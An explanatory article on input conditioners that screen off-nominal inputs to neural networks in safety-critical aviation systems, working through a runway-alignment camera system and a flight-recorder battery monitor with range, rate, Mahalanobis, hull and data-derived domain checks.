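# Input conditioners for neural networks in safety-critical systems

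## What is an input conditioner, and why does a neural network need one?

An input conditioner is software that checks each input to a trained neural network before the network receives it. It blocks, alters or flags values outside the conditions that the designers prepared the network for. Such values may come from a broken sensor, an unusual situation or a deliberate attack. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training program sets from examples. Engineers use these networks to interpret camera images, estimate the condition of machinery and steer vehicles. A system is safety-critical if a wrong output could injure people or destroy equipment. The makers of such a system have to show in advance that it will behave acceptably.

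The term comes from civil aviation. Existing standards for aircraft software assume that engineers write a program from explicit requirements, and they offer no clear way to approve a component whose behaviour comes from data. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored work at GE Research, part of General Electric, to find one. The project's first report, *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), describes a single learned software component made up of a neural network and an input conditioner, which can keep off-nominal values (those outside normal conditions) from reaching the network. Requirements, tests and safety assessment apply to the two parts together. The report's example is a battery monitor for a flight recorder's backup power supply.

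Three years later the same project turned to a harder example, a hypothetical camera system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) renamed the stage an "input filter" and defined its job more precisely. It blocks inputs that are off-nominal with respect to the training data, which prevents the network from being operated outside the scope of its training. The stage's position and purpose did not change. The older name is slightly broader, since conditioning a signal can include correcting it, whereas filtering suggests only passing or blocking it. Both documents are research reports, and neither sets FAA policy.

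### From the sensor to the user of the output

In the runway system, the conditioner sits between the camera unit, which is the upstream component, and the neural network. A camera on the aircraft photographs the runway, and software in the camera unit simplifies the picture. The conditioner then determines whether the simplified picture goes to the network. If it does, the network computes the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and the angle between its nose and the runway. The flight management system, which is the downstream component, turns those two numbers into steering corrections, and the autopilot carries them out.

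The simplification is ordinary pre-processing. The software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, then converts the picture to 128 by 256 grey pixels. It divides these into 128 square boxes and keeps the average of the 16 brightest pixels in each, which leaves an image of 8 by 16 values. Finally, it shifts all the values so that their average is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pre-processing puts every image, good or bad, into the form the network needs. It does not check whether the image is fit to use, which is the conditioner's job.

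In the 2026 design, pre-processing belongs to the upstream component, and engineers verify it separately. Paul and colleagues moved it there because it can change raw sensor data drastically. If images were not pre-processed identically in development, qualification testing and flight, a property that held in the tests might fail on the runway. In the NASA technical memorandum *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) instead count pre-processing and post-processing routines as part of the learned component.

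The position of the boundary affects what a conditioner can detect. After the last pre-processing step, every image has the same average brightness, so a black frame from a covered lens arrives as a uniform grey. A conditioner at that point could still detect the missing contrast, but not the darkness. A designer who wants to check raw brightness has to do so inside the camera unit, before pre-processing removes that information.

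Output monitors are a separate safeguard. They may check a network's outputs for an impossible value, a sudden jump or a disagreement with another source. They can catch a wrong output computed from an ordinary picture, which no input check could do because nothing is wrong with the picture. But they can miss a believable position computed from a useless picture, which an input conditioner can catch. The runway design has both safeguards, since the flight management system compares three parallel channels, each with its own conditioner and network.

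### The basic terms

To judge whether an input is acceptable, engineers first need a statement of what the network is for, called the operational design domain (ODD). Agogino and colleagues define a learned component's ODD as the description, recorded in the requirements, of the input space for which designers intend its behaviour. A whole system's ODD covers its intended operating environment, including all foreseeable conditions. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) gives the example of a driver assistance system meant only for freeways, in daytime and good weather. Such a system might use satellite positioning to identify the road, and a camera to measure the light and check for fog.

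An out-of-distribution input is unlike those drawn from the distribution that produced the training data. Such an input is often outside the ODD too, but not always. A vehicle of a new design on a sunny freeway may be inside the ODD and still resemble nothing in the training set. Conversely, if developers train on night images but seek approval only for daytime use, a night image can be outside the ODD but in distribution. The National Academies therefore recommend a detector for departures from the ODD and a novelty detector for each learned component. An input conditioner can contain either type of detector or both.

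Every conditioner divides all possible inputs into an accepted set, which it passes to the network, and a rejected set. It can err by blocking a usable input (a false rejection) or by letting a bad one through (a missed off-nominal input). For most checks, a stricter threshold gives more false rejections and fewer misses. The National Academies advise choosing a setting that catches essentially all departures from the domain at a tolerable rate of false rejections, and they warn that a detector that relies on machine learning will itself make errors. The tolerable rate of false rejections can be very low, because with a camera running at 30 frames a second, a conditioner that wrongly rejects one good frame in a thousand will do so about every 33 seconds.

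How much either error matters depends on what happens downstream. A failure condition is a behaviour of a component or system that can contribute to harm, and safety assessors list as many as they can find. In the runway study, Paul and colleagues use the term broadly, including cases in which nothing has malfunctioned, such as a wrong output for a normal image that the network had not processed before. They also include cases in which the conditioner correctly blocks an out-of-distribution image and the network therefore produces no output. Blocking does not guarantee safety, because the aircraft could lose its steering data if all the channels stopped producing output at once during a landing. Paul and colleagues class that loss as catastrophic.

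In aviation, the more severe the consequences of a failure could be, the more effort developers must put into preventing it. The design assurance level (DAL) grades this effort from A to E. Level A is for failures that could be catastrophic, which normally means multiple deaths and the loss of the aircraft. Levels B, C and D are for hazardous, major and minor consequences, respectively, and level E is for failures that have no effect on safety. The battery monitor was a level D application. The researchers assumed level A for the runway system so that they could apply their method to the most demanding case.

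### Two meanings of robustness

"Robust" has two easily confused meanings for neural networks, which Paul and colleagues distinguish in a footnote to the 2023 report. A network is robust if minute changes to its input do not disrupt its output, while a learned software component is robust if it responds correctly to abnormal input.

A little electronic noise in a runway picture tests the robustness of the network, while mud across the lens tests the robustness of the component. The 2026 study relies mainly on training to handle noise and slight distortion. It requires the training data to include altered copies of images that cover all known variations that could affect the output, except deliberate attacks. It relies on the conditioner to handle images unlike the training data.

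Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. A network that is very steady under small changes may still compute the same wrong heading for every muddy frame. A conditioner that rejects every muddy frame does not help a network that is too sensitive to noise, because a slightly noisy picture of a runway still looks like a runway and should be accepted. Attackers exploit this sensitivity by using an algorithm to search for a tiny change to the input that drastically alters the output.

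A third concern is generalisation, meaning whether the network performs well on ordinary inputs that were not in its training set. Agogino and colleagues name previously unseen, disturbed and unexpected inputs as separate matters for assurance, and an input conditioner mainly addresses the unexpected ones.

### Why a network produces an output for anything

A conventional program can include an instruction to stop when a reading makes no sense, but a plain neural network has no such instruction. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds stored constants called biases, and passes the results through a simple function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. These operations work on any numbers. The runway network, for example, takes in 128 pixel values and outputs a distance from the centre line and a heading. It would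 also output a distance and a heading for a picture of a hangar wall reduced to 128 values in the same way.

Training fits a neural network to the target function only where there are examples. Suppose a small ReLU network has learned to square numbers from examples between 0 and 1. Its output is a chain of straight segments, which can follow the curve closely if there are enough of them. If the last segment starts at 0.9 with a slope of about 1.9 and the line never bends again, the network computes roughly 18 for an input of 10, while the correct answer is 100. The training score does not reflect this error, because none of the examples were above 1. More bends beyond 1 would change the output, but there would still be no data to support the new value.

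The National Academies describe training data as a specification of what a learned component should do. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety rests on the assumption that the component responds smoothly, so that an input between known examples produces a response between their known responses. Beyond the edge of the data, the component cannot interpolate because there are no known examples on the far side.

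Even within the bounds of the training data, the quality of interpolation in any region depends on how densely the samples cover it, as Paul and colleagues point out. Their safety analysis of the battery monitor led them to put protections around each network so that it would never decide alone on inputs for which its predictions were likely to be poor. They give input combinations outside the bounds of the training data as an example. A combination may fall outside those bounds even if each reading is ordinary on its own.

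### What a change of light did to the runway network

The runway study's network comes from earlier academic work and a public set of images made in a flight simulator. A simulated camera on the right wing of a small Cessna took one picture a second along a single runway in the morning, afternoon, at night and under overcast skies. The developers trained one network on each condition and a fifth on all four together, with about 45,000 training images per condition. Paul and colleagues report each network's loss on separate test images. The loss is based on the squared errors of the two outputs, so lower is better.

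| Training images | Afternoon test | Morning test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.27 | 3.91 | 3.27 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.74 | 2.32 | 2.94 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.88 | 2.62 | 1.17 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.73 | 3.23 | 2.73 | 15.7 |

The network trained on afternoon images had a loss of 3.27 on other afternoon images and 68.9 on night images, about 21 times as much. Because the loss squares each error, typical errors were between four and five times as large at night. The loss combines a distance with an angle, so it cannot be read as metres off the centre line. Pre-processing had already given every image the same average brightness, so the gap must come from differences in the pattern of light and dark.

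A conditioner in front of the afternoon network should obviously reject night images, but it is less obvious whether it should reject overcast ones. The network wasn't trained on overcast images either, yet its loss on them was 3.27, the same as on afternoon images. A conditioner that blocked everything unlike an afternoon would have rejected many usable images. Difference from the training data is a warning sign, but only measurement can establish whether a particular difference does any harm.

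The network trained on all four conditions raises the opposite problem, because it performed poorly on a kind of input it was trained on. Its loss was between 2.7 and 3.7 by day but 15.7 at night. Night images made up a quarter of its training data, so it is not enough for a conditioner to reject unfamiliar inputs, since night images would pass. A lack of night images was not obviously the cause of the high loss, since the network trained only on night images did even worse, at 21.6. If 15.7 is too high for the intended use, the designers have to exclude night from the operational design domain or improve the network, and then write the conditioner's limits to match.

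These results probably overstate how well the network would perform in use, because the training and test images came from the same simulator, runway and model of aircraft. The table does not measure the effect of moving from simulated to real data, which the National Academies list as a cause of distribution shift, their term for a mismatch between training data and the data a system receives in use.

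### Confident errors far from the training data

A network's own output does not reliably show when an input is unfamiliar. Networks that classify inputs usually end with a softmax function, which turns the scores for each class into percentages that add up to 100. Users often treat the highest percentage as the network's confidence, but Paul and colleagues note that it is not a true measure of how accurate a prediction is.

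A ReLU network's softmax confidence can be badly misleading far from the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied an input that moves ever further from the origin in a fixed direction. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function, *f*(*x*) = *Vx* + *a*. Far enough out, the input enters one last region and never leaves it. From there, each score changes at its own constant rate. The score with the highest rate pulls ahead of the others without limit, and softmax converts the growing lead into a percentage that approaches 100.

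For example, suppose two classes have scores of 2 and 1, which softmax turns into a confidence of 73 percent. If the constants are zero, an input ten times as far out has scores of 20 and 10, and the confidence rises to 99.995 percent without any new evidence. The theorem holds for almost every direction if no two classes have identical weights in any region, which should be true of ordinary trained networks. Hein and colleagues conclude that a check on the classifier's output cannot identify such inputs, which is a strong argument for checking the input itself.

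Hein and colleagues note that the theorem requires an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values run only from 0 to 1. It applies more naturally to raw measurements that a fault could make enormous. For such measurements, even a crude conditioner that enforces a fixed range for each reading removes the theorem's main assumption. High-confidence errors can still occur within a bounded range. Hein and colleagues also proposed a training method that lowers a network's confidence on noise images.

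Later experiments gave more mixed results. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, tested networks on eight image and text datasets with altered or unfamiliar inputs. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a small separate model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily that model could do so, the closer the networks' predictions usually came to one constant output, which was roughly the best single answer for a network that had to ignore its input. For a classifier, that answer is a set of probabilities that match how common each class was in training, so the classifier's confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar inputs.

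The researchers traced the effect to the inner layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals, so the stored biases determined most of the output. They also found exceptions, including inputs designed to deceive a network, and they do not claim to know exactly when the pattern will hold. The two findings are compatible because the 2018 theorem describes what happens as an input moves towards infinity, while the 2023 experiments used inputs with many dimensions, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches of familiar objects.

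Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training objective so that the constant output is a cautious one, such as declining to classify. The network will then tend towards caution on unfamiliar inputs. In their test, they set a reward of 1 for a correct class, a penalty of 4 for a wrong one and zero for abstaining, and the approach worked surprisingly well.

If nobody has arranged this, the constant may be a dangerous output. For a network that minimises squared error, like the runway network, the best constant is the average of its training answers. If the training pictures were spread evenly to the left and right of the centre line, that average would be close to zero distance and zero angle. Nobody has shown that the runway network behaves this way. If it did, it would respond to an unrecognisable picture by reporting that the aircraft was almost exactly on course, and a monitor that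 checks for implausible outputs would not flag the error.

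## How can off-nominal values be recognised in a handful of sensor readings?

Input checks are simplest when a network takes in a few sensor readings with a known physical meaning. One example is the battery monitor that Paul and colleagues designed in 2023 for a backup unit that keeps an aircraft's flight data recorder running if the electrical supply fails in an emergency. When aircraft power drops below 18 volts, the unit's battery must run the recorder for 10 minutes, plus or minus one. The monitor is meant to make maintenance less frequent by avoiding needless charging and discharging. It signals for a recharge when the charge is at 30 percent or less, and for a new battery when the battery's health falls below 70 percent.

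Two neural networks estimate the battery's state of health and state of charge, which no sensor measures directly. State of health is the most charge the battery can now hold, as a percentage of what it could hold when new. State of charge is the charge left, as a percentage of the most the battery can now hold. The health network has seven inputs: the voltage and current at the battery's terminals, the voltage and current at the load (the equipment drawing the power), the battery's temperature, the time since the last charge, and the number of charge-discharge cycles. The charge network uses the first five of these at five moments, which makes 25 inputs.

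The training data came from a NASA laboratory, where researchers repeatedly charged and discharged four lithium-ion cells until their capacity had faded by 30 percent, from 2 ampere-hours to 1.4. Paul and colleagues trained the health network on data from three of the cells and the charge network on data from only one. In their 2026 report, they described this application's operational space as fairly simple, but the checks in the written requirements would still pass many readings unlike anything in the training data.

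### Validity and range

A conditioner should first check that a reading is a usable number. A failed calculation upstream can produce the special value "not a number", and in standard computer arithmetic, testing whether that value is above or below a limit always returns "false". A check that rejects readings below the minimum or above the maximum will therefore let it through. The safe check accepts a reading *x* only if *a* ≤ *x* ≤ *b*, where *a* and *b* are the limits. The conditioner should also reject readings that are too old, because a frozen data link can keep delivering the last good value.

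The battery monitor's requirements give a range for every input, but they call for a failure indication for only three of them.

| Input | Permitted range | Failure indication required outside it? | NASA discharge data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal voltage | 0 to 40 V | Yes | Up to 4.2 V |
| Output current | 0 to 3 A | Yes | About 2 A |
| Temperature | −15 to 55 °C | Yes | Room temperature, by one account |
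| Load voltage | 0 to 40 V | No | Not stated |
| Load current | 0 to 3 A | No | About 2 A |
| Time since last charge | 0 to 36 million seconds | No | About an hour per discharge |
| Charge-discharge cycles | 0 to 200 | No | At least 145 |

A load voltage of 400 volts would breach its range, and the programmer would find no requirement for what should happen next.

The permitted ranges describe what the unit may encounter in service, which can be very different from the training data. The time limit is 36 million seconds, or about 417 days, while a 2 ampere-hour cell discharging at 2 amperes is empty after roughly one hour. Another requirement is that the monitor must request maintenance whenever the battery voltage is below 17 volts. Four of the NASA cells in series would reach only 16.8 volts, so a battery built from them would need at least five. Unless an earlier step converts battery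 voltage to volts per cell, every reading from a healthy battery would be at least four times the highest voltage in the training data, and the range check would accept it.

Zero is within the permitted range of every input, so a broken wire that makes a sensor read zero would pass every range check. The 17-volt rule would catch a voltage sensor that reads zero, whatever the networks computed, but nothing in the requirements would catch a temperature sensor stuck at 0 °C.

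### Rate of change and agreement between signals

A rate check compares a reading with an earlier one and accepts it only if |*x*(*t*) − *x*(*t* − Δ)| / Δ ≤ *r*, where Δ is the time between the two and *r* is the fastest believable change. This catches a sudden jump even when the new value is in range. The battery monitor has no requirement for a rate check, but the system requirements include a possible value for *r*, 2 °C a minute, which is the fastest change in surrounding temperature that the backup unit has to work in.

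Using that figure directly could cause false rejections. A battery warms itself as it discharges, so its temperature may rise faster than that of the air around it. Also, if a sensor reports once a second in steps of 0.1 °C, a single step looks like 6 °C a minute. It would be better to measure the rate over a minute or more and set the limit from discharge records. A stuck sensor passes any rate check because its rate of change is zero, so designers often add a check for readings that never vary. A slow drift can still pass both checks.

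Agreement checks use known relations between signals. The battery and load voltages should differ only by the voltage lost in the wiring, which is the current *I* times the wiring resistance *R*. The conditioner can require |*V*(battery) − *V*(load) − *IR*| ≤ *ε*, where *ε* allows for measurement error. With a resistance of 0.05 ohms and a current of 2 amperes, the two voltages should be 0.1 volts apart. If the sensors read 24 and 19 volts, at least one is wrong, although both readings are in range. The check does not show which one is wrong, and it cannot detect the error if both sensors share a faulty reference and are wrong by the same amount.

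Some sensor readings are related in ways that no simple formula describes. Suppose a mechanic fits a new battery but the cycle counter stays at 150. Every reading is in range and changes at a normal rate. In the NASA data, however, a cell ran down noticeably sooner after about 145 cycles than it did when new. The health network's training data doesn't include a count of 150 with a voltage that holds up like a new battery's. To catch this, the conditioner needs a description of which combinations are usual.

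### Distance from the training data

A common description of this kind uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of readings lies from the average while allowing for the way the signals vary together:

*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

Here *x* is the list of readings, *μ* is the average of the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each signal varies and how closely each pair moves together. With a single signal, *D* is the number of standard deviations between the reading and the average.

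Take two signals, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation *ρ* of 0.9. When one is high, the other is usually high too. The formula becomes

*D*² = (*x*₁² − 2*ρx*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

For the point (1.5, 1.5), the numerator is 2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25 = 0.45. Dividing by 0.19 gives 2.37, and taking the square root gives a distance of about 1.5. For (1.5, −1.5), the middle term changes sign, so the numerator is 8.55 and the distance is about 6.7. A range check of ±2 on each signal passes both points. If the training data follow a normal distribution, about 31 percent of ordinary readings lie further out than the first point, and fewer than one in a billion lie further out than the second.

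The threshold has to depend on the number of inputs. For normally distributed data, 99 percent of readings fall within a distance of 3.0 when there are two inputs and 6.7 when there are 25. A distance of 6.7 is therefore only borderline for the charge network, though it would be extraordinary for a pair of signals.

The charge network's 25 inputs are five signals sampled at five moments, and successive readings of a slowly changing temperature are almost identical. This also causes a problem for the formula, which divides by the variation in each direction, so a tiny departure produces a huge distance where the training data hardly vary. For example, if the laboratory held the current at 2 amperes with a standard deviation of 0.01, a load of 1.9 amperes would lie ten standard deviations out. The conditioner would reject it, and nobody could tell from the data whether the network would have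 been wrong. Engineers can set a minimum variation for each direction to avoid many such rejections, but that means accepting some inputs without evidence.

Training on a single cell makes this worse, because the average and covariance then describe that cell rather than batteries in general. A healthy battery with slightly higher internal resistance could fall outside the limits. Designers could run discharges from the other three NASA cells through the conditioner and count the false rejections.

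### Why ranges become weaker as inputs are added

Range checks on *n* inputs accept a box with *n* dimensions, and the training data may occupy very little of it. Suppose that, after rescaling, the data fill a ball that just touches each side of a cube. This is generous, since correlated signals would fill a thinner shape. The ball's share of the cube's volume is

π^(*n*/2) / (2^*n* Γ(*n*/2 + 1))

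where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share is 79 percent for two inputs, 16 percent for five and 4 percent for seven, the number in the health network. For the charge network's 25 inputs, it is about 3 in 100 billion. Nearly all the accepted volume lies towards the corners of the cube, where several readings are far from their averages at once.

Range checks still catch many real faults, such as a shorted sensor, because these push a single reading out of range. Real faults are not spread evenly through the cube, so the calculation shows only how little the separate ranges restrict combinations of readings, not how many faults the checks miss.

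### Neighbours, hulls and density

The Mahalanobis distance assumes that the data form one roughly elliptical cloud, but a discharging battery's voltage follows a curve over time. The average of the points on a curve may lie well off it. Several other methods can model more complicated shapes.

The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance from a new input to the closest training example. Using the *k*-th closest instead prevents a single bad training record from making every input near it acceptable. All the signals need a common scale, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the distance. The flight computer also has to store the examples and search them for each new input.

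A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every training example. In two dimensions, it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. An input *x* lies inside if it is a weighted average of the examples *x*ᵢ:

*x* = Σ *λ*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, with every *λ*ᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ *λ*ᵢ = 1

The hull includes any empty region between groups of examples, so being inside it does not prove that the network is interpolating, although it is sometimes treated as proof. If engineers recorded discharges only at 0 °C and 40 °C, readings at 20 °C could fall inside the hull with no example near them.

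Density methods estimate how common inputs like *x* were in the training data and reject *x* if the estimate is too low. Kernel density estimation places a small smooth bump on each example and adds the bumps. A Gaussian mixture uses a few larger elliptical bumps, and with only one it ranks inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. Density methods can reject inputs that fall in a gap in the middle of the data, but they can also reject legitimate inputs that are rare, such as readings from a flight on the coldest day of the year.

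Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center compared these approaches with their own kernel method in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026). They drew 1,000 examples from regions of known shape, then scored each method on 100,000 new points from a larger area. The score combines precision (the share of accepted points that belong to the region) with recall (the share of points in the region that the method accepts) over all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. They also tested a one-class support vector machine, which fits a boundary around most of the examples, and an isolation forest, which measures how few random cuts it takes to separate a point from the rest.

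| Method | Ring | Two discs | Curved band | Five dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christensen and colleagues' kernel method | 0.990 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0.856 |
| Kernel density | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.692 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.882 |
| Fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.970 | 0.854 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Isolation forest | 0.918 | 0.972 | 0.821 | 0.675 |
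| Convex hull | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

The hull did badly on the two discs and the curved band because it accepted the empty space between or beside them. It scored respectably on the ring because the hole is only a sixteenth of the disc. The five-dimensional region has no dents or holes, so a hull around examples from it cannot include anything outside it. The low score there must come from valid points that the hull left out; 1,000 examples are too few to reach into all the corners.

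Most of the methods that scored well in two dimensions scored worse in five, and kernel density dropped the most. The simple nearest-neighbour check nearly matched the new kernel method throughout. The comparison did not include the health network's seven inputs or the charge network's 25. The drop in scores is a reason to test any such check on the actual signals before relying on it.

### Required temperatures and recorded temperatures

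The backup unit has to operate from −15 to 55 °C, a range taken from a standard for environmental tests on airborne equipment. The temperature of the training data is unclear, because Paul and colleagues say in one passage that the NASA tests ran at room temperature and refer in another to different temperatures. If the tests did run at room temperature, the data cover only a small part of the required range, even allowing for the heat that a cell produces as it discharges.

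The requirements address gaps in the training data only for the outputs. They require examples with states of health and charge from 0 to 100 percent, with no gap wider than 0.5 percent. Discharges at a single temperature could fully satisfy the requirement for state of charge. The requirement for state of health is harder to meet with the NASA data, because the tests stopped when the cells had lost 30 percent of their capacity. That leaves little or nothing below 70 percent health, the level at which the monitor must signal that the battery needs replacing.

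A cold battery delivers a lower voltage under the same load, so a network trained at room temperature might compute too low a charge in the cold and trigger a needless recharge. In the heat, the network might compute too high a charge, and the monitor could fail to recharge a battery that could not run the recorder for 10 minutes. Nobody has published a test of these networks at −15 °C, so the size of either error is unknown.

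If the designer sets the conditioner's limits to the required range, the network will extrapolate on a cold morning, but if the limits match the training data, the conditioner will reject readings in conditions where the monitor has to work. Rejecting readings is also a risk, since the hazard assessment for the backup unit found that losing the estimate could leave the battery unable to supply power, just as a wrong estimate could.

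One solution is to give the network a smaller operational design domain than the component that contains it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical component for use during take-off. The component has to work at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above, but there is too little take-off data from below sea level to train a network. The designers therefore restrict the network to altitudes of zero and above. A take-off at −500 feet is then an outlier for the network but still within the component's domain, so the component has to handle it by other means.

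For the battery monitor, this would mean using the network only at temperatures with enough data and a simpler method at other temperatures. The alternative is to discharge more cells in a climate chamber, which is probably better for a battery this small because the experiment is cheap and would remove the conflict.

### Deriving the limits from data

Engineers have usually written operational design domains from the top down. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a process to meet guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Developers first describe who will use the system and in what environment. They then divide its functions among its parts and list the parameters, ranges and distributions in a table for the part that contains the network. When Werner and colleagues applied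 the process to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, it produced a more detailed domain than earlier attempts had.

Experts can often state the range of a single parameter, but it is much harder to write down how several parameters limit one another. Christensen and colleagues therefore derive the domain from recorded data. Their method places a bell-shaped function on each recorded example, with the value 1 at the example itself and lower values further away. It combines the functions into an overall affinity:

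*α*(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *α*₁(*x*))(1 − *α*₂(*x*)) … (1 − *α*ₙ(*x*))

If a new input has affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 with two examples and almost none with the rest, its total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The input is inside the domain if its total reaches a threshold. The width of each function depends on the typical gap between neighbouring examples, and isolated examples get narrower functions, so one stray record does not add a large area to the domain. The same data always produce the same domain, regardless of the order of the examples. This makes the domain easier to audit than a boundary learned by another neural network.

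Developers set the threshold by conformal calibration. They set aside some valid readings, compute each one's score, and sort the scores in ascending order. For *N* readings and a tolerable false-rejection rate *ε*, the threshold is the score in position *k* = ⌊*ε*(*N* + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 999 readings and a rate of 1 percent, it is the tenth-lowest score. A new reading from the same source then has at most a 1 percent chance of scoring below the threshold. In tests with target rates of 1, 5 and 10 percent, the observed rates were close to the targets, and the method excluded 94 to 99.8 percent of points from outside the true region.

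The guarantee depends on the data coming "from the same source". Readings taken seconds apart in one discharge are not independent evidence, and readings from one cell do not represent a fleet of batteries. The battery monitor's calibration set should therefore consist of whole discharges from cells not used in training. The guarantee also limits only false rejections, not how many off-nominal inputs get through.

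Christensen and colleagues also tried the method on two preliminary neural-network versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one that advises on vertical manoeuvres and one on horizontal ones. They had 622,110 recorded states for the first and 385,925 for the second, along with a known domain for comparison. With a false-rejection target of 10 percent, more than 99 percent of the test points that the method accepted were inside the domain. But it accepted only 59 percent of the vertical system's valid test points and 46 percent of the horizontal system's. These results are consistent with the guarantee, which applies to inputs like the recorded ones. Even with hundreds of thousands of examples, the recordings missed large parts of the domain, as they did with temperature in the battery example, so the method had no data to support accepting points there.

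In another test, the researchers excluded the part of the vertical system's domain where the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and no more than 8 seconds from their closest approach. A convex hull around the remaining examples wrongly accepted 55 percent of new points from the excluded region. The kernel method accepted 4.2 percent, and 0.55 percent when it was also given examples from that region labelled as unacceptable. Labelled examples of bad inputs are therefore worth collecting, though the adjustment based on them is certain to work only at the exact points supplied.

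With a fixed threshold, the method was much less reliable in five dimensions. At 0.5, which had worked well for two-dimensional shapes, it wrongly accepted 86 percent of points outside the true region. The useful thresholds were all very close to 1, so a designer who picked a reasonable-looking number without calibration would have had almost no protection. Computation is a smaller concern. Each check compares the input with every stored example, but 5,000 randomly chosen examples reproduced the vertical system's domain almost as well as all 622,110.

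Limits derived from data may not match the limits of safe operation. Christensen and colleagues point out that the domain will include a dangerous condition if it appears in the recordings and exclude a safe one if it does not. They did not test the method on mislabelled examples or on data that had shifted between development and use. If the domain description omits a parameter, some data may lie inside the domain as written but would lie outside it if the description were complete. Kaakai and colleagues call this novelty. For example, a replacement battery with a different cell chemistry could have ordinary voltage, current and temperature readings even though the relation between voltage and charge had changed. Checks on those signals cannot be relied on to detect the change unless the domain also specifies the type of cell.

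For these reasons, Christensen and colleagues intend their method to support expert-written domains, not replace them. Developers learn most by comparing the two. If the experts require a condition that the data lack, such as a discharge at −15 °C, the developers know which experiment to run next. If the data contain a condition that the experts left out, the recordings may be wrong or a requirement may be missing. Kaakai and colleagues give an example of such an omission: the specification for the take-off component stops at Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the speed of sound), but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed that speed before they finish taking off.

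## How can an off-nominal image be recognised?

Checking that each pixel is within a permitted range catches almost no off-nominal images, although a range check can catch a failed temperature sensor. In a greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 255, any value may be legitimate, from black in a shadow to white on runway paint. Shuffling the pixels of a good runway photograph into a random order produces meaningless speckle, yet every pixel is still in range and the numbers of dark and light pixels are unchanged. An image is usable because of how its pixels are arranged, and a range check on each pixel does not test the arrangement.

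A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, as Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the Swiss company Daedalean. The images a camera could take make up only a small part of all possible combinations of these values, and the boundary of that part is hard to describe. In their 2026 report, Paul and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to define "off-nominal" for complex inputs so that engineers can design an effective filter.

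Practical checks reduce the image to fewer numbers and test those. Cima and colleagues write such a reduction as a function π from the space of images to a smaller space. If π(*x*) is unusual, the image *x* is unusual too. An unusual image can still go undetected, because very different images can reduce to the same numbers, and a check misses any fault that its reduction removes.

### Three boundaries

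A designer also has to decide which boundary to enforce. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three that researchers often confuse: the operational design domain, the training distribution, and the model scope, which is the set of inputs for which a particular network gives an acceptable answer. Nobody can map the model scope exactly, because that would require the correct answer for every possible image.

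A network may perform poorly even on images like those in its training data, as the runway network did at night. Dario and colleagues call this an in-distribution error and count deliberately altered images as one known cause.

These boundaries call for different kinds of check, and some of them need the network to run first.

| Kind of check | What it tests | When it can run |
|---|---|---|
| External conditions | Position, attitude, time, weather | Before the network |
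| Image quality | Exposure, blur, blockage | Before the network |
| Reconstruction error | How well a second network can rebuild the image | Before the main network |
| Feature distance | Values in the network's inner layers | After part of the network |
| Output score | The network's final values | After the whole network |

Feature and output checks can only withhold an answer that the network has partly or wholly computed, so they are not strictly input conditioners. Researchers often call them out-of-distribution detectors anyway, but Dario and colleagues reserve that name for checks on the input, because an unusual value inside the network could come from an unusual image or from the network handling an ordinary image badly.

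### Conditions outside the image

The simplest checks use other sensors. For landing, Dario and colleagues defined a cone of airspace in front of the runway. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Roll and yaw must stay within 10 degrees of zero, and pitch between −8 and 0 degrees. The check accepts an image only if all six values are in range. Satellite navigation and motion sensors can supply these values, and engineers can verify such rules with conventional methods.

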